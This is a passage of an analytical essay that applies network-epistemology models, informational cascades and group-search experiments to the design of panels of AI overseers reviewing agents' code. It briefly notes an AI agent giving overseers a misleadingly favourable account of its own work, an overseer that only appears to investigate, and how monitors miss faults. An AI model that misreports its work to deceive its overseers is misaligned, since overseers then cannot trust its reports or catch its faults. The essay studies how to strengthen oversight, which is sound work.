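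Suppose the four researchers in Zollman's example adopt a standard of this kind instead of separating. They share every result but agree to complete 20 tests of the new treatment before anyone may drop it. The chance that they eventually abandon it falls from 44% to about 24%, which is lower than the 30% for C and D working apart. All four also stay fully informed. The drawback is that they must run all 20 tests even when the new treatment is worse and the first few results make that fairly clear.

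A panel of overseers could adopt a similar rule that nobody may close a suspicion until the panel has made a certain number of checks. This would weaken the third premise of the case for separation, that the benefits of reading each other's reasoning don't make up for the loss, because the panel would avoid one of the losses and keep all the benefits.

### When more contact is better

Willingness to explore can reverse the result. Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, simulated groups of eight who usually chose the option with the better record so far, but tried the other one with a fixed probability. The worse option always paid 0, while the better one paid 1 on average with a standard deviation of 9, so its results were often misleading. Members in a cycle earned more than those in a complete network when they rarely explored, but less when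 they explored often.

If everyone keeps trying both options, the group keeps learning about both, and more contact just gives them more data. Rosenstock and colleagues found both effects when they ran the model with exploration rates of 5% and 35%, and both weakened as the better option's advantage became easier to see.

Scientists may not explore enough on their own. As Wu and O'Connor explain, each would rather leave the unpromising work to others and learn from the results, so Kummerfeld and Zollman suggest that funders should sometimes pay for unpopular and risky research. This should be less of a problem for AI overseers, which have no careers to protect. A designer can assign one overseer to keep investigating a suspicion after the others have lost interest, and let it read everything they write. The model does not cover whether that overseer would investigate seriously or only appear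 to.

More contact also helps when someone in the network is determined to mislead. *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (Holman and Bruner, 2015) begins with diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. By 1954, four randomised trials with more than 2,000 women had found no benefit. But doctors in the United States still wrote about 100,000 prescriptions a year throughout the 1960s, while the manufacturers kept promoting the drug.

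In Holman and Bruner's model, a company tests only its own, slightly inferior drug and reports inflated results to every doctor. In one example, the rival drug works for 51% of patients and the company's for 50%, but the company reports an average of 53%. When all the doctors use the better drug, they hear about the company's drug only from the company, and eventually one of them tries it. That doctor's honest results then help expose the exaggeration, and they help more when more colleagues see them. In the second half of a 2,000-round simulation, six doctors used the better drug 42% of the time when connected in a wheel and 63% of the time in a complete network.

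The company could reach every doctor in both networks, and only the links among the honest doctors differed. The closest parallel in oversight is an AI agent that gives each overseer a misleadingly favourable description of its own work. Yang and colleagues found that some overseers trust such descriptions. If one overseer checks the description against the code and finds it false, separation prevents the others from learning this before they give their verdicts.

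Holman and Bruner then let the doctors decide whom to trust. Each doctor compared a source's results with their own expectations and gave the source less weight if the gap was too large to be chance. With a bias of 8 percentage points, doctors in the fixed network almost never came to prescribe the better drug, while those who could adjust their trust prescribed it 80% of the time. Large exaggerations were easier to detect than small ones. But some doctors kept trusting the company because its earlier reports had shaped their expectations, so its new ones looked normal. An overseer that reads the agent's own account before checking anything could be misled in the same way.

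Reading can also be one-way. Wu and O'Connor describe simulations by Wu in which a small group reads everyone else's results but doesn't share its own, as scientists in industry often do. The small group reaches the truth more often. The others have less information, so they spend longer testing options that look poor, and the small group learns from what they find. In science this is unfair, because the small group benefits from the others' work and gives nothing back. On a panel, there would be no objection to letting one overseer, or the engineer, read all the others while they remain unable to read one another.

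### Overseers that search and overseers that only grade

The doctors' bad luck does lasting harm because their beliefs determine what evidence they gather next. Zollman notes that the outcome would be different if they were "passive observers", since they could then still receive evidence about the new treatment after they had all lost faith in it. The two unlucky results leave D's belief at 0.463, so one favourable result from elsewhere would raise it to 0.564, and D would start testing again. Four more favourable results than unfavourable ones would convince even A, the most sceptical.

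The same distinction runs through the wider field. In a review of work on networks and belief, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), Zollman separates models in which information simply arrives from models in which people must search for it. The benefit of diversity described here belongs to search, and only to difficult searches. Experiments in which people search for good solutions agree that limiting what they see of each other can sometimes help. (Where information simply arrives, a group can still go wrong if its members pass on verdicts without the evidence behind them, but that is a different mechanism.)

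Overseers that all grade one fixed transcript are passive in this sense. If one of them becomes convinced that the transcript is harmless, the others can still read the incriminating line. The same is largely true of the judges in CodeVisionary, who work from reports that another agent prepared. They may have other reasons not to read one another's reasoning, but these models don't provide one. The agent that prepares the reports does search for evidence, and when it misses something, all three judges miss it too.

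The agents that search Anthropic's code for bugs in parallel are much closer to the doctors. So are the three overseers of the login service, if each can run only a few checks. Suppose the existing tests never revoke anyone's access. They will pass whether or not revocation works, so running them, like prescribing the old treatment, gives no information about the suspected fault. An overseer that suspects a problem has to trace the revocation code instead. If two overseers do this and accurately report finding nothing in the first file, a third that was about to open the next file may go back to the ordinary tests because of their reports, leaving the fault undiscovered.

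How often this happens depends on how much a single check reveals. In software, one check is often decisive, because a test in which a dismissed employee can still log in proves that the fault exists. Rosenstock and colleagues' results suggest that separation would then slow the inquiry without improving it. Separation is more useful when each check reveals little, for instance when overseers try to work out from an agent's behaviour whether it is hiding something. Zollman's effect is also strongest in small groups, and most panels have only three to nine members. However, a panel that must report within minutes has no time for hundreds of rounds, and an overseer that gives a verdict after a single look never chooses a second test.

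Language models may also not search as the doctors in these simulations do. A model may keep pursuing a suspicion it considers unlikely, or drop one it considers likely. Direct evidence is only beginning to appear. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) placed groups of language-model agents on different networks for a search task, and its authors knew of no earlier study that had done so.

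Even a fixed record can require a search if it is long enough. If an agent's log runs to 10,000 pages and each overseer has time for 200, the overseers must choose which pages to read. Three overseers who share their early impressions may all read the same 200 pages and leave 9,800 unread.

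## Sharing evidence, beliefs or verdicts

The doctors in Zollman's model tell their colleagues how many patients each treatment cured. Overseers may tell one another much less. If they learn only whether the others approved or objected, they don't see each other's evidence, so the panel can go wrong even when nobody has to search for evidence.

### How verdicts can bury evidence

In an informational cascade, people have good reason to copy those who chose before them and ignore what they know themselves. The economist Abhijit Banerjee described this problem in 1992, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) described it independently.

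The usual illustration is a bag of marbles that is equally likely to be 70% red and 30% blue or 70% blue and 30% red. People take turns drawing a marble, looking at it in private and putting it back. Each person hears all the earlier guesses before announcing which colour they think is more common. They all want to guess correctly, and they toss a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose the bag is mostly red, but the first two people happen to draw blue.

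1. The first person says "blue". This multiplies everyone's odds that the bag is mostly red by 0.3/0.7, which brings them from 1 to 0.43.
2. The second person also says "blue". The others can't be sure that this person drew blue, because someone with a red marble would have had one marble each way and tossed a coin. The probability of hearing "blue" is 0.65 if the bag is mostly red (0.3 plus half of 0.7) and 0.85 if it is mostly blue. The odds fall to 0.43 × 0.65/0.85, or 0.33.
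3. The third person draws red, which multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3 and brings them to 0.76. That is still below 1, so the third person says "blue" too.
4. The fourth person knows that the third would have said "blue" with either marble, and so learns nothing from that guess. The fourth is now in the same position as the third and says "blue" whatever the draw. So does everyone afterwards.

Most of the later marbles are red, but nobody hears about them. Everyone is honest and makes the best guess they can with the information they have.

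Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula implies that a long queue of people whose marbles are right 70% of the time ends in a wrong cascade 24.7% of the time. People late in the queue are therefore right about 75% of the time, hardly better than the 70% they would get by relying on their own marbles. A majority of nine people who guessed separately would be right about 90% of the time. If everyone showed their marble instead of announcing a guess, people later in the queue could count the marbles, and correct ones would soon outnumber misleading early ones.

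The problem can appear with only three overseers. Suppose each is right 70% of the time on its own. If they are separated, their majority is right 78.4% of the time, and all three are wrong together 2.7% of the time. If they report in turn and hear the earlier verdicts, as in the marble game, the majority is right 74.2% of the time and all three are wrong together 19.5% of the time. The coin tosses account for part of the difference. If the second overseer always sticks to its own finding when the evidence is balanced, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, as it was under separation. But all three are still wrong together 9% of the time, so unanimous mistakes, which give an engineer no warning, are more than three times as common as under separation.

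A cascade can form only when people hear from others before committing to a judgment. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a journal referee who learns that another journal has rejected the paper, and who should therefore lean towards rejecting it. The judges in CodeVisionary each write down a score before seeing anyone else's, so no cascade can form in the first round, although one could still form when they revise their scores.

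Cascades are also easy to break with evidence. Suppose a hundred people have said "blue" and someone shows everyone a single red marble. The odds rise from 0.33 to 0.76, and the next person to draw red will have odds of 1.8 and say "red". The hundred guesses carry so little weight because everyone knows that all but the first two were copies. Strong private evidence can also break a cascade, since, as Zollman notes, the argument depends on nobody being able to draw anything convincing enough to outweigh everyone else's guesses. An overseer that has seen a dismissed employee's account log in has that kind of evidence.

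People in laboratory versions of the game don't follow the theory exactly. According to Zollman's review, some trust their own marble when they should copy earlier guesses, which helps the people who guess after them. But people also fail to realise that guesses made late in a cascade add no information, and evidence that should be strong enough to break a cascade sometimes doesn't.

### Four kinds of message

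In some simulations of scientific communities, including some of Zollman's, communities do better with less contact between scientists, while in others they do best with as much as possible. In *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, Assaad (2025) argues that the results differ because the simulated scientists share different kinds of information. To test this, Assaad simulated several kinds of communication using the same evidence.

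Ten agents try to find out whether a hypothesis is true, which it is. In each of 100 rounds, every agent runs one test, and the result is correct with a fixed probability, which Assaad varied from 0.51 to 0.9. Each agent has between two and eight neighbours. Four copies of the group receive identical test results and use them differently:

- In the first copy, the agents have no contact.
- In the second, each agent passes its latest result to its neighbours, who treat it as their own.
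- In the third, agents average their beliefs. Half the weight goes to the belief that an agent's own results support, and half to the mean belief of its neighbours.
- In the fourth, agents give only testimony. Each says "yes" if its belief is above 0.5 and "no" if it is below, and its neighbours count every such report as one more test result.

Assaad scored each agent by how close its final belief was to the truth.

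| What agents pass on | Unbiased agents | Biased agents, weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Third | Second |
| Test results | Best | Third |
| Beliefs, which are averaged | Second | Best |
| "Yes" or "no" | Worst | Worst |

With unbiased agents, only testimony ever led a group to agree on the wrong answer, and it did so often. To see how, suppose the right answer is "yes", all ten agents hear one another, and their tests are right 60% of the time. Each result or report then multiplies or divides an agent's odds by 1.5. If six of the first ten results are wrong, every agent hears more "no" than "yes", and by the next round all ten say "no". Each agent then hears nine "no" reports per round, which divide its odds by 1.5⁹, or 38, while a "yes" from its own test multiplies them by only 1.5. With this setup, the group ends up convinced of the wrong answer about 21% of the time. If the agents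 had shared their results instead, each would have seen 1,000 of them by the end, and it would have been practically impossible for most of them to be wrong.

Unlike the people with the marbles, these agents treat a neighbour's hundredth "no" as new evidence, although it mostly reflects what the neighbour has heard from others. A more careful agent would discount it. Assaad's fourth rule therefore gives a pessimistic picture of testimony, but the marble game shows that careful agents can fail too.

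### Biases that cancel and biases that don't

Assaad also ran the simulation with agents that misread evidence. Each agent had its own bias, drawn at random from −0.1 to 0.1, and after every result it multiplied its odds by an extra factor of e raised to the power of that bias. For an agent with a bias of −0.1, the factor is 0.905, and its effect compounds with each result. Ten tests that are right 60% of the time typically give six favourable results and four unfavourable ones, which should multiply the odds on the truth by 1.5², or 2.25. The biased agent multiplies them by 2.25 × 0.905¹⁰, or 0.83, so it becomes less confident in the truth even though the evidence supports it.

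More evidence makes this agent's judgement worse. With eight neighbours who share their results, it reads nine times as many results as it would alone and becomes sure of the wrong answer much sooner. When tests were right no more than about 60% of the time, groups that shared evidence did worse than groups without contact. Groups that averaged their beliefs did best, because some agents were too confident in the hypothesis and others not confident enough, and their errors partly cancelled out.

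The biases cancelled because Assaad drew each one separately from a range centred on zero. If all ten agents had shared a bias of −0.1, and their tests had been right less than about 61% of the time, they would eventually have settled on the wrong answer whether they had no contact, shared their results or averaged their beliefs. Only testimony could sometimes have led them to the right answer, if that answer happened to gain an early lead. The biases of AI overseers are probably somewhere between independent and identical. Kohli's nine judges all leaned towards whichever answer came first, and Baumann and colleagues raised AI reviewers' scores just by having a language model rewrite the papers. Neither averaging nor separation removes a bias that every member of a panel shares.

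Where averaging does help, it doesn't require the overseers to read each other's output. Each can report its degree of confidence separately, and a program or an engineer can average the figures afterwards. Assaad's result for biased agents therefore supports collecting beliefs rather than bare verdicts, but it isn't a reason to let the overseers read each other.

The average of several opinions can also differ from the belief that the combined evidence supports, and Hahn, Assaad and Burton (2024) use simulations in *Opinion Averaging versus Argument Exchange* to show when this happens. Suppose two overseers each think there is an 80% chance that a code change is faulty, so their average is 80%. If they started from even odds and relied on unrelated findings, each finding supports odds of 4 to 1, and together they support 16 to 1, or 94%. If both relied on the same line of code, 80% is right.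 Nobody can tell which case applies without knowing what evidence each overseer used.

### Much evidence, from similar sources

Sharing evidence can also go wrong among agents that interpret it without bias. *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (Stein, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) simulates 100 agents that must decide which of two states of the world is true. Each starts with one observation and knows how reliable it is. The average reliability is only about 59%, so a sizeable minority starts out favouring the wrong state. The agents then repeatedly pick partners, receive observations from them and update by Bayes's rule.

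Stein and colleagues varied how many observations an agent could receive at each meeting and how strongly agents preferred partners who already agreed with them. When agents could receive many observations and had no such preference, nearly everyone reached the truth. When they could receive many but mostly met like-minded partners, the group split into two confident camps, and accuracy was lowest. When they could receive only a few, the results were middling whichever partners they chose.

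Averaged over 70,000 runs, raising the capacity to share by one standard deviation increased the group's gain in accuracy by 0.22 standard deviations when the preference for like-minded partners was average. Each standard deviation of extra preference reduced this benefit by 0.16. On these figures, more sharing harmed the group only when the preference was more than about 1.4 standard deviations above average, close to the top of the range. For agents that had started on the wrong side, the harm began at about one standard deviation above average. Even in the worst setting, agents on average finished closer to the truth than they had started. The pattern was also weaker when observations were more reliable, because fewer agents then began with a wrong belief.

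The title calls these crowds Bayesian, but their agents don't account for how the evidence they receive was selected. Each agent shares evidence for an answer in proportion to how strongly it believes that answer. An agent that is 90% sure of the wrong answer and can send ten observations sends the nine strongest for that answer and the one strongest against it. The recipient makes no arithmetic errors, but it treats the ten observations as though nobody had selected them. If it knew how its partner chose them, it could allow for that and would be less easily misled.

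Three overseers who all read one another's reports can't choose like-minded partners, so the main result doesn't apply to them directly. It would apply to a larger system in which overseers choose whose reports to read, or in which software sends each report to overseers who already suspect the same thing. But the selection of evidence is a problem for panels of any size.

### Leaving out the objections

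Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) studied this selection separately in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*. Their framework, NormAN, gives agents individual findings that count for or against a claim with different strengths. All agents interpret a finding in the same, correct way. They also recognise findings they have already received and don't count them again, so the runaway effect of testimony can't occur.

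In one set of runs, 50 agents could all hear one another, and each began with one finding. When agents shared a random finding from those they knew, they all eventually learned every finding and reached the same belief. The same happened, more slowly, when they usually shared the finding they had heard most recently. When they shared their best finding in favour of the view they currently held, their beliefs stayed scattered. Once an agent had sent its best finding, it had nothing new to offer unless it learned a stronger one or changed its mind, so the exchange stopped while many weaker findings remained unshared.

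Nobody in this model is trying to mislead. Giving only one's best reason is a sensible way to save a reader's time, and most people would call it good writing. But it can hide a fault, as an invented version of the login case shows. Two overseers start with even odds that stored permissions outlast a dismissal. Four findings bear on the question:

- A comment in another file says that a routine there clears stored permissions. This divides the odds of a fault by 5.
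- No test ever revokes anyone's access. This doubles the odds.
- The revocation code is older than the code that stores permissions. This doubles them too.
- The storage code has no function for deleting a single entry. This also doubles them.

The four findings together give odds of 8/5, or a 62% chance of a fault. The first overseer has found the comment and the missing test, so its odds are 2/5 and it leans towards approval. The second has found the other two, so its odds are 4 and it leans towards objecting. Each then sends the other the finding that best supports its view, so the first sends the comment and the second sends one of its two. Both end up with odds of 4/5, a 44% chance of a fault, and both approve.

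The two overseers agreed by honestly exchanging relevant evidence and weighing it correctly. Neither deferred to the other or counted any evidence twice. If the first overseer had also mentioned the missing test, which weakened its own case, the second would have had all four findings and kept objecting.

Another family of models addresses the same question for scientists who defend rival theories. *Epistemic Effects of Scientific Interaction* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) represents a theory as a tree of 85 arguments, each of which takes a researcher 30 days to explore fully. Arguments from one theory can attack those of another, and an attacked argument counts as defended only if its own theory contains an answer to the attack. Researchers move to a rival theory when it has clearly more defended arguments than their own. They share everything within small teams, and once a week they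 may also report recent findings to someone outside the team.

Borg and colleagues compared researchers who reported all their recent findings with researchers who left out the attacks they had found on their own theory. Communities that reported the attacks were clearly more successful at finding the best theory, and only slightly slower. More frequent reporting also helped communities of 30 or more, even when a strong rival made the best theory harder to identify. This contrasts with Zollman's finding for difficult questions, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because even the researchers who reported most often in Borg's study spoke to one outsider a week, far less contact than in Zollman's complete network.

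An earlier version of the model suggests that the harm done by the omissions depends on a panel's composition. In *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2016), leaving out attacks hurt communities whose teams each worked on a single theory, but it made little difference when each team contained people working on different theories. This is probably because team members shared everything, so a mixed team heard about a theory's weaknesses from colleagues working on other theories. The study used only 100 runs per setting, compared with 10,000 in the later study.

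People may also look for evidence selectively, before they decide what to report. Myside bias is the tendency to seek and produce mostly arguments for one's own view. *An Agent-Based Model of MySide Bias in Scientific Debates* (Dupuis de Tarlé, Michelini and colleagues, 2024) found that this bias had less effect on a simulated community when its members shared a standard for filtering out weak arguments, and also when equal numbers of people started on each side. A panel that begins with two approvals and one objection doesn't meet the second condition.

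### What written reasoning passes on

An overseer's written reasoning combines several of these messages. Its findings are like the test results in Assaad's second group, and its verdict is like the testimony in the fourth. The reasoning often also includes a degree of confidence.

The best reason to let overseers read each other's reasoning is that it contains their findings. With verdicts alone, three approvals look like three reasons to approve, even if all three are based on the same passing test. A reader who also sees the findings can count that test once, as the NormAN agents do.

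A verdict would add nothing for an ideal reader who had all the findings, just as someone who has seen the first two marbles learns nothing more from hearing two people say "blue". The verdict becomes informative when the reasoning leaves out some of the evidence behind it, or when the reader doubts its own interpretation of that evidence. Both must be common with long code changes. The verdict then stands for evidence the reader can't see, which makes it useful but also means it can start a cascade.

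Deleting the final verdict doesn't always solve this, because the reasoning before it often contains smaller verdicts. In the login case, one approving overseer writes that another part of the service handles revocation. If the overseer never opened that part of the code, this is a guess, even though it reads like a finding. In Qiu and Gill's experiment, the reply that persuaded the critic to drop a real bug was the same kind of claim. If an overseer cites a file and line number for a claim, the reader can check it instead of having to trust the writer.

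An overseer's written reasoning may also include only the evidence that suits its verdict. An overseer that has decided to approve a change will probably explain why the change is safe and leave out its two small concerns. Like Stein and colleagues' recipients, a reader may then get accurate findings and weigh each one correctly, but the selection is biased towards the verdict. Verdicts that overseers reach separately don't have this problem, because each overseer still bases its verdict on everything it found, including what it would have left out of its explanation.

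None of these simulations covers the steps that lead from a finding to a conclusion. *Capturing Argument in Agent-Based Models* distinguishes between arguments as reasons, arguments as links between premises and conclusions, and the moves people make in a discussion. NormAN's agents exchange only reasons, since they already agree on what each one implies. Overseers also tell one another why a finding matters, which may be the most valuable thing they can share. The two overseers that approved the login change had probably read the lines that store the permission check, but they had not considered what happens when someone loses access.

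The same explanations can also spread a misreading. In Assaad's biased groups, averaging worked because each agent misread the evidence differently. If the other overseers adopt one overseer's interpretation, they all come to share the same bias, which averaging can't remove. Designers could avoid this by sharing only the findings, each with its file and line number, and having each overseer interpret them alone. But the two overseers that approved the login change might then reread the decisive lines and still not see what was wrong.

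## Laboratory experiments with connected and separated groups

People may not search and copy the way simulated scientists are programmed to, so researchers have put volunteers into artificial networks and controlled whose work each of them could see. In some experiments, volunteers search for a good solution and learn their score after every try, rather like overseers choosing which part of the code to test. In others, they estimate a number and get no feedback until the end, which is closer to overseers grading a fixed transcript.

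### Searching for a good solution

Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, asked groups of people to guess numbers. Each guess earned a score, which the person's neighbours in the network could also see. Members of a group tended to gather around one solution even when another was just as good. When the problem rewarded wide exploration, groups did better if links mostly joined near neighbours, which let different clusters try different things. When it needed less exploration, groups with more long-range links did better. *Learning along with others* (2013) describes a systematic relation in which groups gain more from a network that preserves local neighbourhoods as good solutions become harder to find.

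In *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), Mason and Watts had groups of sixteen people search a map for hidden high payoffs over 15 rounds. Each person saw where three neighbours had looked and what they had earned. The experiment used eight networks with average path lengths from 2.20 to 3.87. Average path length is the number of links on the shortest route between two people, averaged over all pairs. Groups with shorter paths, where information spread faster, earned more, even on complex maps. Zollman's review wrongly lists this experiment among those in which limiting information helped.

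The evidence for this finding is weaker than its reputation suggests, though. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* reanalyses 232 of the human games and finds that average payoffs fell by 4.65 points for each additional step of path length. If path length made no difference, a slope that large would appear about 1% of the time when each game is treated as a separate observation, but about 8% of the time when only the eight networks are compared. Everyone had exactly three neighbours in all eight networks, so the experiment tested how the speed at which news spreads affects payoffs. It can't show whether people would have done better or worse with fewer links, or with none.

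Mason and Watts thought that sharing did little harm because people copied only partially and imprecisely. In the reanalysis, people chose a spot close to a neighbour's previous choice 54% of the time, and the average distance between group members fell from 43 squares to 10, so the groups never gathered on a single point. How people copy may matter as much as whom they can see. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reports simulations in which fast networks did better when members copied the most common solution among their contacts, and slow networks did better when members copied whoever was doing best.

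### When the answer needs two lines of work

*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) offers another explanation. On a map, a person stuck on a mediocre hill can jump anywhere in one move, but many real problems don't allow such jumps because each discovery depends on earlier ones.

Their own task had this property. Students mixed three ingredients at a time to make a remedy for a virtual virus, and certain mixtures unlocked new ingredients. Discoveries followed two separate paths, A and B. A player who reached the third level of one path could get no further without the third-level ingredient from the other.

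The 144 students worked in groups of six, with 12 groups in each of two arrangements, and each student had 72 tries. In the fully connected groups, everyone saw all the others' mixtures after each try. The partly connected groups were split into three pairs, which worked separately from each other for the first 36 tries. After that, one member at a time visited another pair for three tries and then returned to their own pair.

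Half of the fully connected groups reached the end of path A and a third reached the end of path B, but none reached both. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups reached both, and all seven went on to combine the two. With so few groups these proportions are rough, but chance alone would produce a gap of seven to none only about once in 200 experiments. The fully connected groups did better early on. But their members adopted a useful new ingredient within two tries almost 70% of the time, so the whole group soon followed one path, and switching to the other then looked like a step backwards. These groups produced their best remedies after only 35 tries on average.

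Separating the pairs didn't guarantee that they would take different paths. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to take the same path. In the other two, the pairs started on different paths, but a visit led everyone to settle on one of them too early.

Derex and Boyd built the task so that only a combination of both paths could succeed, so their result isn't a general argument for isolation. But some software faults can also be found only by combining separate lines of work. In the login example, one overseer might study how the service stores permissions and another how it revokes them, and the fault appears only when someone combines their findings. If both had read an early report about storage, both might have studied only storage.

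Fewer or slower connections also helped in a more realistic setting. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* describes a data-science competition in which groups with inefficient communication networks significantly outperformed those with efficient ones in every trial.

### Contact that comes and goes

Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, varied how often people saw their partners' solutions, rather than whose solutions they saw. Groups of three worked on the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a map and returns to the start. Each map had 25 cities, and each person had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds to improve their route. Some people saw their partners' latest routes every round, some every third round, and some never.

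| Contact | Trials in which the group found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Average quality of routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | Good |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | Equally good |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 | Worse |

The difference between 48.3% and 44.1% could easily be chance, so intermittent contact didn't clearly beat isolation at finding the best answer. It did beat constant contact, and groups with intermittent contact had better routes overall than isolated people did.

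The person with the best route in a group had no better route to copy, but still improved most when contact followed a period apart. A worse route can contain a good stretch that the best one lacks, and people who had been working separately had more such stretches to share. Groups in constant contact got close to the shortest route more often but then stalled. Their members were within a few corrections of it in 18.5% of rounds, but improved only 2.9% of the time. With intermittent contact, members were that close in 10.6% of rounds and improved 8.9% of the time.

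In a further set of trials, people could reload their own best route with one click. This reduced exploration much as constant contact had, and people in all three arrangements then found the shortest route in 38% to 39% of trials. So a person's own earlier work can limit their exploration as much as a colleague's work can. An overseer that keeps its first report in view while it looks for more faults might also explore less.

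Bernstein and colleagues don't expect breaks to help with simple problems, or with problems so irregular that part of one solution is useless in another. Their players could also see the length of every route on the screen, so a good argument could never make a bad route look better than it was. Overseers usually lack this advantage.

### The map game with language models

Working apart produces variety only if the searchers differ. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* repeated the Mason and Watts game with groups of 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. Before any contact, the copies chose the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, so choosing independently produced almost no variety in where they started.

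Adding one sentence that told each copy to pick its first point at random raised average payoffs by 9.4 points, while the choice of network changed them by less than 3 points. With random starts, groups found the peak or its immediate surroundings in 62% to 76% of games, depending on the difficulty of the map, compared with 25% to 54% without them. Once starts were random, shorter paths also helped, as they had helped people.

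The models copied more than people did. They chose a point close to a neighbour's last one 77% of the time with the original instructions and 86% with random starts, and by the last round the members of a group were only two or three squares apart. Their copying was also less discriminating, since the correlation between how much an individual copied and how much it earned was 0.69 among people but only 0.25 and 0.42 among the models. These results come from one fairly small model and one set of instructions, and newer models may behave differently. But for a panel of copies of a single model, they suggest giving each overseer a different starting point.

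### Estimating a number

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues had 144 students in Zurich answer six factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland. The students took part in 12 sessions of 12, and each answered every question five times, alone in a cubicle. Between answers they saw either nothing, the average of the group's estimates or everybody's estimates, depending on the question. They earned money for accuracy in every round but not for agreeing with each other.

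When people saw others' estimates, their own estimates became much more similar, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. People nevertheless grew more confident. The truth also tended to fall near the edge of the group's range of estimates or outside it, so anyone relying on that range would be misled.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, where everyone had the same number of contacts, a centralised network, where one person had far more than the rest, or a control group without contact. The questions again asked for numbers, such as the calories in a meal. Contact made the group's estimates more accurate in decentralised networks but undermined them in centralised ones.

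An example with three people is enough to show how both results can arise. Suppose the true answer is 100 and the three guess 40, 90 and 110, so their average is 80.

- If everyone moves halfway to the average, the guesses become 60, 85 and 95. The average is still 80, but the range no longer includes the truth.
- If only the person who guessed 40 moves halfway to the average, the guesses become 60, 90 and 110, and the average improves to 87.
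- If the other two see only the guess of 40 and move halfway towards it, the average falls to 60. Had they seen only the guess of 110, it would have risen to 95.

When everyone revises equally, the spread of estimates narrows but the average stays the same, which is roughly what Lorenz and colleagues found. The average improves when the people who are furthest off revise most. Bernstein and colleagues attribute the gains in Becker's experiment to poor estimators being less confident and so revising more. In a centralised network, the result depends on whether the central person happens to pull the others in the right direction.

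### Why the two estimation studies disagree

Unequal influence can't be the whole explanation, because the Zurich groups had no central member. The two studies also measured accuracy differently. Becker and colleagues tested whether a group's ordinary average moved closer to the truth. Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean, which multiplies n estimates together and takes the nth root, so that a few enormous guesses count for less. This was a reasonable choice, because the true population density was 184, while the first guesses had an ordinary average of 2,644 and a geometric mean of 132.

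The choice between the ordinary average and the geometric mean can reverse a result. Suppose the truth is 200 and five people guess 50, 100, 100, 150 and 2,000. The ordinary average is 480 and the geometric mean is 172. After seeing the other guesses, the person who guessed 2,000 changes to 400, and nobody else changes their guess. The ordinary average falls to 160, which is much closer to the truth, but the geometric mean falls to 125, which is further from it.

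Zurich students who made extreme guesses also had more influence than the design suggests. Where people saw only the group's average, one wild overestimate could raise it far above what anyone else had guessed. This seems to have helped slightly, because the geometric mean of the first guesses was too low on all six questions and the inflated average drew people upwards. On questions that people tend to overestimate, the same pull would have made the estimates less accurate. Similarly, *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq and colleagues, 2020), a reanalysis of four experiments with 4,002 participants, found that whether contact helped depended on the combination of how centralised the network was and how the first estimates were distributed.

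The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. A group's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. In the first case of the three-person example, that is 1,267 − 867 = 400 before contact and 617 − 217 = 400 afterwards. So if the spread shrinks and the group's error stays the same, the members must have become more accurate on average. Contact made the individual students in Zurich more accurate and left their collective answer roughly unchanged, but it removed the disagreement that would have shown an outsider how uncertain that answer was. Becker and colleagues showed that contact can improve the collective answer too, but a more accurate average doesn't restore that sign of uncertainty.

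Lorenz and colleagues also noticed that first guesses varied more when people knew nobody would see them, mainly on the questions about crime. They suggest that people who expected an audience avoided guesses that might look foolish. If overseers do something similar, even their first verdicts may be more cautious when they know others will read them.

More contact doesn't always make a group more accurate, even when its members have equal influence. Zollman describes one experiment, by Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson (2015), that compared a fully connected group with a small-world network, where most links are local and a few run further. People in the small-world network made more accurate estimates, both individually and collectively. A model in which everyone averages what they hear predicts that the fully connected group should be among the best.

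### Which patterns carry over

Difficulty mattered in some of the search experiments but not all. Restricted contact helped on hard number-guessing problems and on the two-path remedy task, but in the map game, networks with short paths kept their advantage even on complex maps. A designer would need to know whether a panel's problem lets an overseer abandon a poor line of inquiry with little loss, which can't be inferred from the problem's difficulty alone.

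Equal influence protects a group's estimates, but it isn't always best. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* finds that a central member can help a group that is searching, provided information flows both ways along the links. When the central member passes on a discovery, others can try it for themselves, which they can't do with a numerical estimate.

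The experiments most consistently support having people work separately before they have contact. In both experiments that alternated separate work with contact, the groups had the variety of separated people and much of the benefit of connected ones. The estimation studies followed a similar order, with everyone guessing privately before seeing anyone else's guess. Becker's result, which looks like the best evidence against separation, therefore supports letting people revise their first answers after contact, but not showing them others' answers before they give their own.

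In nearly all of these experiments, people exchanged only numbers or finished solutions. Participants in Zurich could not explain to each other why a guess of 2,000 was absurd, or talk each other out of a correct answer.

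## Scientific fields and review panels

Working scientists, unlike the volunteers in Zurich, can see the reasons for one another's conclusions. Researchers in different laboratories who test the same claim read one another's papers, and reviewers who have scored the same grant proposal or conference paper often discuss it afterward. Their work therefore offers evidence of what happens when experts share full arguments about questions that matter to them.

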